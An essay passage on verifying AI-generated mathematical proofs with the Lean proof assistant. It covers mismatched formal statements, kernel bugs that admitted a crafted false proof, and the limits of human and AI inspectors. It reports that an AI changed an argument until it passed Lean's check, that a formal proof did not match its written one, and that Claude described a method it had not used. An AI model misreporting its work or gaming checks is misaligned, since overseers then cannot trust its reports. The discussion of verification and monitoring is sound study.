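Mathematics offers the strongest case for judging AI work from outside. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can check every result. The proof assistant Lean removes much of the need for trust. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and software checks every step.

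In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted core, called the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter who wrote a proof, how they found it or whether anyone understands it.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of combined human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. The proof had 13 million lines, which would take five months to read at one line a second without a break.

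OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow came with a Lean version the same month. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed the same kind of check, according to Naru News' *What is a formal proof*. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of it.

These are real successes for judging AI work without understanding how the AI did it. But someone still has to check that the formal statement says what people think it says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

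For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as properly written, though nobody could prove it. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Lean has therefore not checked the claim about the conjecture. OpenAI never said that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have thought so.

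Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. Understanding the theorem's statement means checking about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list, and considered the proof the best evidence that those definitions were right. That makes some sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

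The committee that examined OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, had a similar experience. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that its theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which a proof checker cannot detect.

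Lean checks only the formal proof, not the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to its written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until it passes Lean's check. This is no reason to doubt the theorem, because the formal proof doesn't depend on the written one. But the written proof could still contain mistakes, much as Claude added 36 and 59 correctly and then described a method it hadn't used.

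DeMillo and Lipton raise a more fundamental objection in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and they think a flood of unread proofs overwhelms that process. This is a reasonable worry about mathematics, where understanding is much of the purpose, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know that a program has a certain property. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 took a middle position, recommending that formal proof supplement existing practice (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

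The kernel can have flaws too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in the Tildes post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

According to Lean's release notes (2026), a separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Suppose each checker wrongly accepted one in 1,000 ordinary faulty proofs. If their mistakes were independent, only one in a million would get past both checkers, but someone who knew about both bugs could write a proof that got past both checkers every time. Developers fixed both bugs before the autumn's major proofs.

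People can't state most of the work they give to AI as exactly as a theorem. Software can prove that a company's accounts balance, but not that a payment had an honest purpose. Proof works well for the part of a job that people can specify exactly, and they have to supervise the rest in other ways.

### Trusting the inspectors

Supervisors who have specialists inspect an AI system have to decide whether to trust them, since the specialists may have their own reasons to withhold information.

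The Yang–Mills committee faced this problem when it withheld OpenAI's material while checking it. By early November, mathematicians were pressing for publication. The committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but the 1,147 written pages would have to wait (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). On 25 November the committee released everything it still held. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short delay was useful, but decided that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it.

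Other AI systems could also do the inspecting. In July, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol helped Patrick Hulin find another bug in Lean's kernel, according to the notes for an earlier Lean release. Developers could confirm the bug themselves, so nobody had to trust the model. But a report that an AI inspector found nothing wrong is much harder to confirm.

Suppose one task in 100 contains a serious hidden fault, and an AI inspector misses one fault in ten during trials. If it does equally well in real use, one task in 1,000 will contain a fault that gets through. But if developers trained the inspector and the system it inspects on similar data, both may overlook the same things. In the worst case, the inspector would miss every fault, and the supervisor would probably become more confident in the system even though the risk had not fallen.
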